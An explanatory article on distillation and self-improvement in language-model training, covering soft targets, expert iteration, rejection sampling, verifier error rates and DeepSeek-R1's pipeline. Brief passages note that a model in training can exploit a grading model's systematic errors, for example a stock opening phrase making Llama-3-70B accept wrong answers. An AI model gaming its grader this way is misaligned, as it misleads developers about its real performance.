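# Distillation in frontier AI training: how earlier models' outputs help build the next model

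## What does it mean to train a new model on an older model's outputs?

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. For large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the teacher is often an earlier model from the same company. Its output may be text for the student to imitate, grades on the student's own attempts, or the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. Researchers first used distillation to make small, cheap copies of large models. AI companies now also use it to help build their strongest models, though it is less obvious why that should work.

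A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, so that these probabilities improve by some measure. The stages of training differ mainly in what text the model is trained on and how improvement is measured.

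### The stages of training, and where an older model comes in

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The model reads trillions of tokens of web pages, code and documents and learns to predict each next token. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. An older model can write some of the documents used in pretraining. It can also serve as a teacher while the new model, the student, reads ordinary human text. At each position, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to all possible next tokens, as well as to predict the token that actually came next. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes experiments that measure how well this works as the student, teacher and dataset grow.

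Mid-training comes next. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term to a 2024 OpenAI job description, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition. According to *ReMiT* (2026), developers usually make two changes at this stage. They shift the training mixture from general web text towards science, code and worked reasoning, and they rapidly shrink each adjustment to the weights, which helps stabilise what the model has learned. Most of the text can be machine-written. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) states that mid-training for Solar Open, a Korean and English model, used 1,150 billion tokens, about 80% of them synthetic. Developers can also use a teacher's probabilities at this stage. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) describes a method in which the student writes its own continuations of passages from the training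 corpus and a frozen teacher scores them.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In one part of it, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce chosen example responses. People once wrote most of these responses. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of a textbook on post-training, Lambert judges that responses from stronger models have largely replaced human-written ones, with some exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems. Synthetic datasets have grown with this shift, from about 10 million tokens in Alpaca, a well-known set from 2023, to around 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3, from 2025.

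In the other part, reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes attempts and training adjusts it towards those that score well. An older model can do the scoring. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model revised answers against a list of written principles and then picked the better of two answers. Lambert calls it the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in this kind of training. A newer variant gives the grading model a rubric for each prompt. If a user asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit, the rubric might require exactly five, each from a different culture. Part of the appeal is price, since a human preference judgement costs a dollar or more and a model's costs less than a cent.

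Older models also write training problems for new models. Developers give an older model a few example problems and ask for thousands more, which they use in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the new model might not copy any answers, because the older model supplies only the problems and developers can grade the new model's answers with an answer key or a test.

### Distillation as compression

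The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). Averaging the predictions of many separately trained networks almost always beats using a single network, but running them all for millions of users takes too much computing power. Rich Caruana and collaborators had already shown that one small model could learn much of what such an ensemble had learned. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, all at Google, proposed a different technique for doing this.

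An ordinary training label is a bare fact: this picture shows a BMW. A trained network produces more than that. It may give a small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the ratio between those two wrong answers reflects how the network generalises. Hinton and colleagues therefore trained the student on the teacher's full set of probabilities, which they called soft targets. Because the informative numbers are often tiny, they enlarged them with a temperature $T$. If the network's raw score for class $i$ is $z_i$, its probability becomes

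$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

If the teacher gave scores of 10 to the BMW, 5 to the truck and 0 to the carrot, the probabilities at the normal setting of $T=1$ would be about 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%, and the difference between truck and carrot would barely affect the student's training. At $T=5$ they would be roughly 67%, 24% and 9%. The student trains at the high temperature and uses $T=1$ afterwards.

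On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one trained in the usual way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft targets. In another test, the student's training images included no 3s. After a single number controlling how readily it answered "3" was corrected, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, having learned what a 3 looks like only from the teacher's probabilities on other digits. In speech recognition, a single model classified 58.9% of audio frames correctly, an ensemble of ten classified 61.1% correctly, and a single model distilled from the ensemble reached 60.8%.

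The meaning of "distillation" soon broadened. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis, already used the word for any transfer of knowledge from a "cumbersome" model to a convenient one. By July 2026, Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) listed uses that have little to do with compression. Developers merge several specialists into one model, usually of the same size, or have a model learn from a version of itself that has seen a hint. The word also has a hostile sense. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 lists "distillation attempts" among the things the company's safeguards detect, meaning outsiders who harvest a model's answers to train their own. In all these uses, one model learns from another's outputs or token probabilities, whatever their sizes and whoever owns them.

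### Copying text and matching probabilities

The simplest method is to have the teacher write complete responses, then train the student on them with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer needs only the text, so this works even when the teacher is available only through another company's API. At each position, the training data records only the token the teacher sampled.

Matching probabilities carries more. Let $q(a)$ be the teacher's probability for token $a$ at some position and $p(a)$ the student's. Training reduces

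$$-\sum_a q(a)\log p(a)$$

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. SFT on the teacher's text is the same formula with all of $q$ piled on a single token. If the teacher gives "therefore" 60% and "so" 35%, a student copying text sees one of the two, while a student matching probabilities learns that both are fine and in what proportion. The price is access to the teacher's numbers, and usually a shared tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, because otherwise the two models' probabilities refer to different units.

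Developers also choose whether the student trains on text written by the teacher or by the student itself. A student trained on the teacher's responses must continue its own text when in use. One mistake in a long calculation leaves it continuing a text that the teacher would never have written and that is unlike anything in its training. Results from imitation learning, as used in robotics, suggest that such errors can compound. With a small error rate $\epsilon$ per step, the worst-case total error over $T$ steps (here $T$ is a length, not a temperature) can grow as $\epsilon T^2$. Correcting the learner on sequences it produces itself can reduce this to roughly $\epsilon T$. Lambert warns that the bound is only an analogy for language models and not a guarantee, though the success of such corrections in practice supports the intuition.

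That remedy is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a post-training software system, contrasts it with conventional distillation on text "which the student would rarely produce on its own". The score for a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. The student therefore gets a score for every token, whereas RL with an answer key gives it one for a whole attempt. If the student wrote a token to which it gave a probability of 50% and the teacher gives 5%, the score is $\log 0.05 - \log 0.5 \approx -2.3$, and training makes the student less likely to write that token in that spot.

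Having a teacher score the student's own tokens has limitations. A low score discourages the token the student chose without pointing to a better one, and Song and Zheng explain that this does little to directly promote a good alternative if the student gives it almost no probability. Even a strong teacher can mislead the student when it has to continue from the student's muddled, half-finished argument.

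### Measuring a gain

Amplification means using extra compute or tools to get better answers from a model than it gives in one ordinary attempt. For example, a developer might ask the same question 64 times and take the most common answer. A verifier is anything used to check whether an attempt is right, such as a suite of tests that a program must pass.

Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves 30 of 100 problems on the first try and 70 at least once in 50 tries, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@50 is 70%. Training that raises its pass@1 towards 70% makes the model more reliable, but does not necessarily enable it to solve any problem it could not solve before.

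The absolute frontier is the highest capability any model has reached, regardless of cost. A model advances this frontier if it proves a theorem that no earlier model could prove on any budget, but not if it only matches last year's best model at a tenth of the price.

### The puzzle

A student trained only to copy its teacher should not outperform it, because a perfect match would reproduce the teacher's probabilities exactly, including its mistakes. Real students usually do worse than that. Song and Zheng cite work in which a larger teacher produced a weaker student because the gap between teacher and student was too wide, and other work in which students learned a teacher's style of answering without its competence.

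The leading developers openly train stronger new models on older models' outputs. European law now requires them to publish a summary of their training content, using a template described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated synthetic data for Astra, along with unnamed internal and third-party models. It also states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model, so whatever Astra took from its predecessors came through training and not from inheriting their weights. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra the most intelligent model in the world and reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

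Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which the company then considered its most capable model, lists "synthetic data generated by other models" in the training mix but does not name those models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names the Gemini 3 family as a source of synthetic data, but it covers the whole family at once, so a reader cannot tell which model's outputs were used to train which other model.

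Developers can improve an older model's outputs by amplification and filter them with a verifier before training a new model on them. DeepSeek did this when it built its reasoning model R1 partly on the output of an earlier model. The evidence on how far this approach can go bears on three claims that are easy to confuse.

The disclosures above confirm that developers train new models on older models' outputs, but little else. Neither OpenAI nor Google gives the quantity of synthetic data or the stage at which it entered training. *GPAI Training Transparency*, an audit by the Dublin research group AIAL, found 80 such summaries but could not find one for another 46 models that needed it. It gave Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

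Another claim is that older models' output makes a new model better, or lets it be trained with less compute. Testing this requires training the same student with and without the teacher. In the MNIST experiment, a clean early example, the student made 74 errors with the teacher and 146 without. More recently, according to Hugging Face, Alibaba distilled small Qwen3 models from a large one and got better results than with RL, in about a tenth of the computing time. Neither result advanced the frontier, since in each case a stronger teacher already existed.

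The strongest claim is that the practice produces a more capable frontier model than the same compute would produce without it. A developer with a fixed stock of chips can use some of them to run an older model that writes, solves and filters problems, or use them all for a bigger pretraining run and more RL from scratch. The claim holds only if the first plan produces the more capable model. The comparison is complicated because training the older model also took compute, although a developer can spread that compute over many uses. Astra's 98% doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI changed its pretraining, RL and alignment methods together, and the score reflects all of those changes.

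## How can a student come to exceed its teacher?

A student can exceed its teacher if it trains on something better than the teacher's ordinary answers. Developers get that better material by amplification, then train the student to give the improved answers directly. With a set of maths problems, the loop runs like this:

1. The teacher attempts each problem many times, say 16.
2. A verifier, such as an answer key, checks every attempt, and the developer throws out those that fail.
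3. The student trains on the surviving solutions by supervised fine-tuning (SFT).
4. The student becomes the new teacher, and the developer starts again, ideally with new or harder problems.

The training in step 3 is plain imitation, and the improvement comes from making repeated attempts and checking them. Since the developer already has answers to the training problems, the loop is useful only if the student also gets better at problems it has not seen.

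### Learning from search in board games

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called this loop expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and tested it on Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a board of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Their expert was Monte Carlo tree search, a strong but slow program that chooses a move by simulating thousands of games and exploring the promising lines further. Their apprentice was a neural network that picks a move immediately.

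At first, the network only imitated the search. After training on about 400,000 of the search's moves, it played roughly as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. The network was then used to steer the search towards promising moves, and this combination won 97% of games against the plain search. Consulting the network halved the search's speed, but using that time to run twice as many simulated games without the network won only 56%. The improved search became the new expert, a new network learned from it, and the cycle repeated. Later networks, playing without search, comfortably beat the searching experts from earlier in training.

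The search tries each move a different number of times, and a network can be trained to predict either those proportions or just the final choice. Both versions predicted the search's moves about equally well, but the network trained on proportions was about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win roughly 57% of games against the other. Like Hinton's soft targets, the proportions contain information about the moves the search did not choose. The finished program won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program with hand-written Hex knowledge, when both ran 10,000 iterations per move. A stronger version of MoHex existed, but the team could not obtain it.

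DeepMind developed the same algorithm independently for Go, with about 100,000 times as much computation, and then generalised it. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the result, AlphaZero. For each position, its network outputs a probability $p_a$ for every move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of how the game will end. The search uses both and returns better move probabilities, $\pi_a$. AlphaZero plays against itself until the rules give a result $z$, and training then reduces

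$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing large. The sum is the formula for matching a teacher's probabilities, with the search as teacher and the bare network as student. The squared term ties the network's estimate to the actual result of the game.

AlphaZero began with random play and used no human games, so its strength wasn't limited by that of any human player or older program. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew 72. Most of the hardware produced training data, with 5,000 chips generating games and 64 newer ones training the networks. AlphaZero also searched during its matches, so these results don't measure the network's strength without search.

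### Tasks with no final score

Unlike a game of chess, a plan for a city's transit system doesn't produce a result soon enough to train on. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version of the loop for such tasks, called iterated amplification or iterated distillation and amplification. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains to give the combined answer in one step. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes this as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), which is a human answering questions with access to M.

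At first the model's answers are useless, so the person can answer only easy questions. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones. The scheme depends on several copies of the model doing better together than one copy does alone.

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five toy problems. In one, the model received a table mapping each of 64 numbers to another and had to work out where a given number ends up after as many as 64 steps. A question about 16 steps can be split into two questions about eight steps. The model learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with training on the correct answers, and used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split up questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short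 program split the questions in these tests, so they don't show whether people could do the same for messy real questions.

### From game moves to reasoning traces

Early language-model versions of the loop mostly replaced tree search with a cruder method, in which the model writes out its reasoning and researchers keep whatever reaches the right answer. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They showed it ten worked examples, had it write a reasoning trace and an answer for thousands of questions, fine-tuned the original model on the traces that ended correctly, and repeated the process with the improved model. The resulting model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Among models trained to answer directly, without reasoning, GPT-J scored 60.0% and a version of GPT-3 about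 30 times larger scored 73.0%.

Questions that GPT-J always got wrong contributed nothing to this training. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a step they called rationalization. They gave the model the correct answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training. This raised the CommonsenseQA score from 68.8% to 72.5%. In a separate test, one round with hints raised the model's accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32%.

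In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied the loop to Google's much larger PaLM 2 models, calling the method ReST-EM. They dropped the hints, which in early trials had produced too many traces that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. Instead, they sampled 32 attempts at each problem in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 64 at each problem in APPS, a set of programming problems. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. The largest PaLM 2 model gained 6.34 percentage points on MATH and 6.4 on APPS.

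Repeating the loop improved the model more than collecting extra data once. On MATH, the large model scored 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, but only 40.3% after one round with three times as many solutions. Training on the model's own solutions also worked better than training on human-written ones, even with one solution per problem from each source. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because the model's solutions were closer to what it would write anyway.

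These results come from models that are now long obsolete. Much of this work has since moved to reinforcement learning (RL), which updates the model continually as it makes attempts. Singh and colleagues had avoided RL because of the compute it requires. The simpler filter is still used as one stage of larger pipelines, including the one DeepSeek used for R1.

### What the filter does to the teacher's answers

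Drawing many attempts and keeping only the accepted ones is rejection sampling, and its effect on the student has an exact form. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the teacher's probability of writing response $y$ to problem $x$. Let $r(x,y)$ be 1 if the verifier accepts the response and 0 if it does not. The accepted responses then follow the distribution

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x)\,r(x,y')}$$

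This is the teacher's distribution conditioned on acceptance. The denominator is the share of the teacher's attempts that the verifier accepts. SFT pushes the student towards the distribution its examples come from, so the student learns $q$, not $p$.

Suppose a teacher solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, using algebra in 15% and a diagram in 5%. A perfect verifier removes the failed 80%. Of the accepted solutions, 75% use algebra and 25% use a diagram, so each method is five times as common as before and the ratio between them is unchanged. A student that copied this filtered distribution exactly would solve the problem every time. Perfect imitation can therefore produce a student better than its teacher, provided the student imitates only the accepted solutions.

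The filter can only reweight what the teacher already writes, and with a limited number of attempts it can miss rare successes altogether. If the teacher succeeds with probability $s$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 16 independent attempts is

$$1-(1-s)^{16}$$

If the teacher attempts a problem 16 times, the chance of at least one correct solution is 97% when its success rate is 20%, 15% when the rate is 1%, and 1.6% when it is 0.1%. To reach 97%, the developer would need about 350 attempts on the 1% problem and about 3,500 on the 0.1% problem. Even among problems that the teacher sometimes solves, the easy ones yield far more correct solutions. On average, 16 attempts produce 3.2 correct solutions at a 20% success rate and 0.16 at 1%.

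A problem that the teacher never solves has no direct effect on the student's weights, however many attempts the teacher makes. The training objective adds up $r(x,y)\log p_{\text{student}}(y\mid x)$ over all the attempts, and each failed attempt has $r=0$, so it adds nothing. The student may still learn to solve the problem indirectly, by training on others. When Zelikman and colleagues ran their addition test without hints, the model was generally poor at sums of a given length until it became good at sums one digit shorter. Researchers disagree about how far such steps can take a model.

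### When the verifier makes mistakes

Now suppose the verifier accepts a share $a$ of right answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones. Out of all attempts, a fraction $sa$ are right and accepted, and a fraction $(1-s)b$ are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{sa}{sa+(1-s)b}$$

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 20% of the model's answers are right, then right answers make up $0.19/(0.19+0.04)$, or 83%, of what the verifier accepts. If only 1% are right, they make up $0.0095/(0.0095+0.0495)$, or 16%. The verifier's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second there are 99 wrong answers for every right one, so it accepts about five wrong answers for each right one it accepts.

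| Teacher's success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 83% |
| 1% | 15% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

With this verifier, a problem the teacher never solves can harm the student. If all 16 of the teacher's answers are wrong, there is a 56% chance that the verifier accepts at least one, and the student then trains on it. More attempts do not help, because the number of attempts does not appear in the formula. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the special case where the verifier accepts every right answer, and adds that heavy sampling can make matters worse in practice, because a hard problem that would have produced no accepted answers in a few attempts eventually produces one.

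Many real verifiers are less accurate than the one in this example. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects measurements of their accuracy. In one, a language model judged answers to MATH problems with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. If those are its error rates on wrong and right answers respectively, only 38% of the answers it accepted from a teacher with a 20% success rate would be right. Another grading model rejected 39.2% of correct responses but accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones, though this was on a test set with artificially corrupted answers. With the same teacher, 88% of the answers it accepted would be right. The second grader is much better for building a training set, because a developer can replace the right answers it rejects by sampling more.

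RL experiments suggest the same, though the damage was small. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with added verifier errors. With a standard RL method, rejecting 10% of right answers lowered the model's average score on six benchmarks from 48.4% to 47.8%, and accepting 10% of wrong answers lowered it to 46.8%. But the added errors were random, and a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's systematic errors. *Checking the Checkers* cites tests in which a single symbol or a stock opening phrase made Llama-3-70B accept wrong answers about 80% of the time on average.

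Even a faultless answer key can let bad reasoning through. A model that guesses on a five-option multiple-choice question picks the right letter a fifth of the time, and when it does, any nonsense it wrote before the answer enters the training set too.

### Why checking has to be easier than producing

An answer key comes from outside the model. If a model has to grade its own work, it is less obvious why filtering should help. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a condition for it. Let $J(f)$ be the average score of a model $f$, and let $f_g$ stand for the same model's answers after a verifier $g$ has filtered them. The generation–verification gap is

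$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f)$$

In the worked example, the gap is 63 points when the teacher succeeds 20% of the time (83 minus 20) and 15 points when it succeeds 1% of the time. If the verifier accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero. A student's improvement over its teacher is at least the gap minus whatever it loses by copying imperfectly.

Song and colleagues had base models from several families write 128 answers to each problem and then grade them. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen-1.5 72B answered 74.6% correctly, and filtering the answers by its own yes-or-no grades added 3.6 points. The smallest models in the study gained almost nothing from most grading methods.

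On trivia questions, no Qwen-2 model gained as much as one point from filtering, including the largest, which answered 41% correctly. If a model hasn't learned who won an election, it can't recognise the right name either. On small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained anything, even though checking a completed grid is far easier than filling one in. Qwen-2 72B produced correct grids 8.8% of the time, and filtering added 17 points. So even when a task is easy to check in principle, the model must be able to do the checking. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar threshold on logic puzzles, where self-training helped only models that already had an accuracy of about 30%.

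A better verifier widens the gap. As the generator improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to spot, which narrows the gap. This suggests that the loop should slow down as the student improves, unless the verifier improves too.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, ask what a model can learn from its own judgement. They start from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, which implies that self-training cannot create information the model does not contain. They argue that self-training can, however, reduce the computation needed to draw out knowledge the model already has, which they call sharpening.

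A model's knowledge can be hard to extract. Suppose its first token is A with probability 60% or B with probability 40%. After A, its probability spreads over many continuations, none above 10%. After B, one continuation has 90%. The most probable complete response therefore begins with B. Its probability is $0.4\times0.9=36\%$, against at most 6% for any response that begins with A. But a model that takes the most likely token at each step starts with A, so it misses this response. Scoring a finished response is easy, while finding the best one can require an impractically long search. Sharpening does that search during training, so the student can give the response without searching.

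In tests with seven models and six tasks, Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses and kept the one to which the model gave the highest overall probability. This often beat choosing token by token, and training on responses selected this way kept some of the gain when the model made only one attempt. Their theory also shows that filtering followed by SFT works only if the original model gives good responses enough probability for sampling to find them, a condition they call coverage. They show that RL can in theory get around this requirement if it deliberately explores unlikely responses.

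### What amplification adds to a single attempt

Some forms of amplification only use more compute to draw on what the model already contains. One is having the model think for longer. Before fine-tuning, GPT-J scored 20.9% on CommonsenseQA when it answered directly, about what guessing would give, and 36.6% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Another is sampling many answers and taking the most common one. Before fine-tuning, PaLM 2-L scored 44.0% on MATH by voting over 64 answers per question. After three rounds of ReST-EM, it scored 41.9% with single answers, so training had not captured the full gain from voting. Voting on the trained model's answers gave 48.8%.

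Other forms bring in information from outside. An answer key or a test suite shows whether an answer is correct, which the model could not reliably judge alone. With tools, the model can retrieve documents through a search engine or run a program to see what it does. AlphaZero's search combined more compute with outside information, since the rules of the game determined which moves were legal and who had won.

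People can add information by correcting a teacher's solutions or supplying examples of their own. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a system that uses a little human-written material to keep a self-training model from drifting or becoming repetitive.

New problems also help because a right-or-wrong verdict is most informative when the result is most uncertain. A problem that the student always or never solves is therefore of little use. As the student improves, it reliably solves more of the original problems, so the developer has to find others. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), the model itself writes new problems for each round, and the system removes any that duplicate problems from earlier rounds.

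### How many rounds help

A model that grades its own answers to a fixed set of problems usually stops improving quickly. Song and colleagues found that the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Gains can also end quickly when the labels are correct. In ReST-EM, the second round on APPS made the model worse, probably because it had overfitted to a training set of only 2,342 problems. *Better, Faster* (2026) reran STaR and ReST-EM for five rounds on medical questions, and the performance of both rose and then fell. A variant that collected more of the difficult examples kept improving, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

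The number of useful rounds varies with the task. *ImProver 2* (2026), which trains a model to tidy up formal proofs, got most of its improvement in two or three rounds. *UCoder* (2025), which selects programs by running them and comparing their behaviour, did best with six rounds for a 7-billion-parameter model, five for a 14-billion-parameter model and four for a 32-billion-parameter model.

A model can stop improving even when it writes its own problems. In R-Zero, one copy of a model writes problems and another answers each of them several times. The most common answer serves as the answer key. The problem-writer earns the highest reward when about half the answers match it, which keeps the problems near the limit of what the solver can do. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. After each round, they fitted a small language model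 to the data and measured how much harder the next round's data was to predict, to gauge how much of it was new. By round 3, this measure detected nothing new. Accuracy peaked at round 4 and later declined.

*R-Diverse* (2026) reports an even sharper fall for R-Zero, whose average score on mathematics tests dropped from 49.1% at round 3 to 42.9% at round 5. A modified version that produced more varied problems improved in all five rounds and reached 52.6%.

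The verifier can also improve along with the student. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) revives iterated amplification to do this. The system trains a judge on pairs of answers, one of which should be better because of how it was produced. For some pairs, the copy of the model that writes the problems splits a task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the problem-writer combines the results into one answer. The other answer is the solver's single attempt at the whole task. The judge learns to prefer the combined answer, and so to recognise work slightly better than the solver's usual standard. J-Zero kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the systems it was compared with got worse after two. The name refers to training from "zero data", but the judge started as an existing reward model, which brought in some outside information.

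*RemoteZero* (2026) compares fixed and growing training data for a system that reasons about satellite and aerial images. On a fixed training set, the sixth round added only 0.52 percentage points to the system's test score. When the developers kept adding new images, the large gains continued.

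## What did DeepSeek-R1 gain from the outputs of R1-Zero?

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is the best-documented case of a large model learning from its predecessor, R1-Zero. R1-Zero had learned to reason through reinforcement learning (RL) alone. DeepSeek edited a few thousand of R1-Zero's reasoning traces and used them as R1's cold-start data, the examples a model trains on before its own RL begins. After further training, R1's writing was far more readable than R1-Zero's, and R1 was much better at contest programming. It did slightly better on one mathematics contest and clearly worse on another. DeepSeek did not report a version of R1 trained without R1-Zero's traces, so their exact contribution is unknown.

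Alibaba followed DeepSeek-R1's training recipe for its larger Qwen 3 models, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still treats the recipe as the standard reference for training reasoning models with RL.

DeepSeek first described the models in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), which it later expanded. In September 2025, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to clarify technical details, including the kinds of data it had used. Between the January paper and the revision, R1-Zero's reported score rose from 71.0% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a contest for strong American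 high-school students, and from 73.3% to 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The R1-Zero scores below are the revised ones unless marked otherwise.

### How R1-Zero learned to reason

DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave this base model problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, but no worked solutions. The prompt required the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own tags, and set no other requirements.

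The rewards came from simple rules. For a maths problem, a program compared the model's final answer with the correct one and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it ran the model's code on tests. Another reward encouraged the model to use the tags properly. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. It also did not use a neural network as the judge, because the model might have learned to exploit it.

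DeepSeek updated the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same problem, which earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. Each attempt then gets a score, its advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

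If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is about +3.9, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

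GRPO also limits how far the model moves. Let $\rho_i$ be the updated model's probability of writing attempt $i$, divided by the probability the model gave it when it wrote the attempt. For each attempt, training maximises

$$\min\bigl(\rho_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

Clipping removes the incentive to push $\rho_i$ more than $\varepsilon$ away from 1 in the direction that training favours. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference copy with the latest model so that the model could still change a lot over thousands of updates.

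An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished attempt. This is difficult when the reasoning is long, because the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In DeepSeek's tests on MATH, carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO, so GRPO's main advantage was needing less memory, computation and tuning.

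During training, R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its accuracy on the hardest of the five difficulty levels in MATH rose from about 55% to 90%. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. Training did not directly reward longer reasoning or checking.

R1-Zero's base model may have already seen such reasoning in web text written by another company's reasoning model, so DeepSeek also tested RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1. After about 10,000 RL updates, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. RL can therefore produce a good deal of this ability without a reasoning model to copy.

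The base model still has to be good enough for RL to improve it. In early experiments with another 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one, RL brought no meaningful gain on AIME. As the responses got longer, the models began to repeat themselves. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only after it moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more.

DeepSeek also tried the kind of tree search that had worked for AlphaZero, but could not get the model to keep improving over successive rounds. An unfinished text has far more possible continuations than a chess position. When DeepSeek limited the search to cope with this, it could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a network to judge unfinished solutions, and DeepSeek found this network hard to train. R1's pipeline relies on RL and repeated sampling instead.

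### From raw traces to cold-start data

R1-Zero was hard to use. Its reasoning was difficult to read and mixed English and Chinese within a single trace, and it then gave only the bare answer. Because it was trained only on reasoning problems, it was also poor at writing and general requests.

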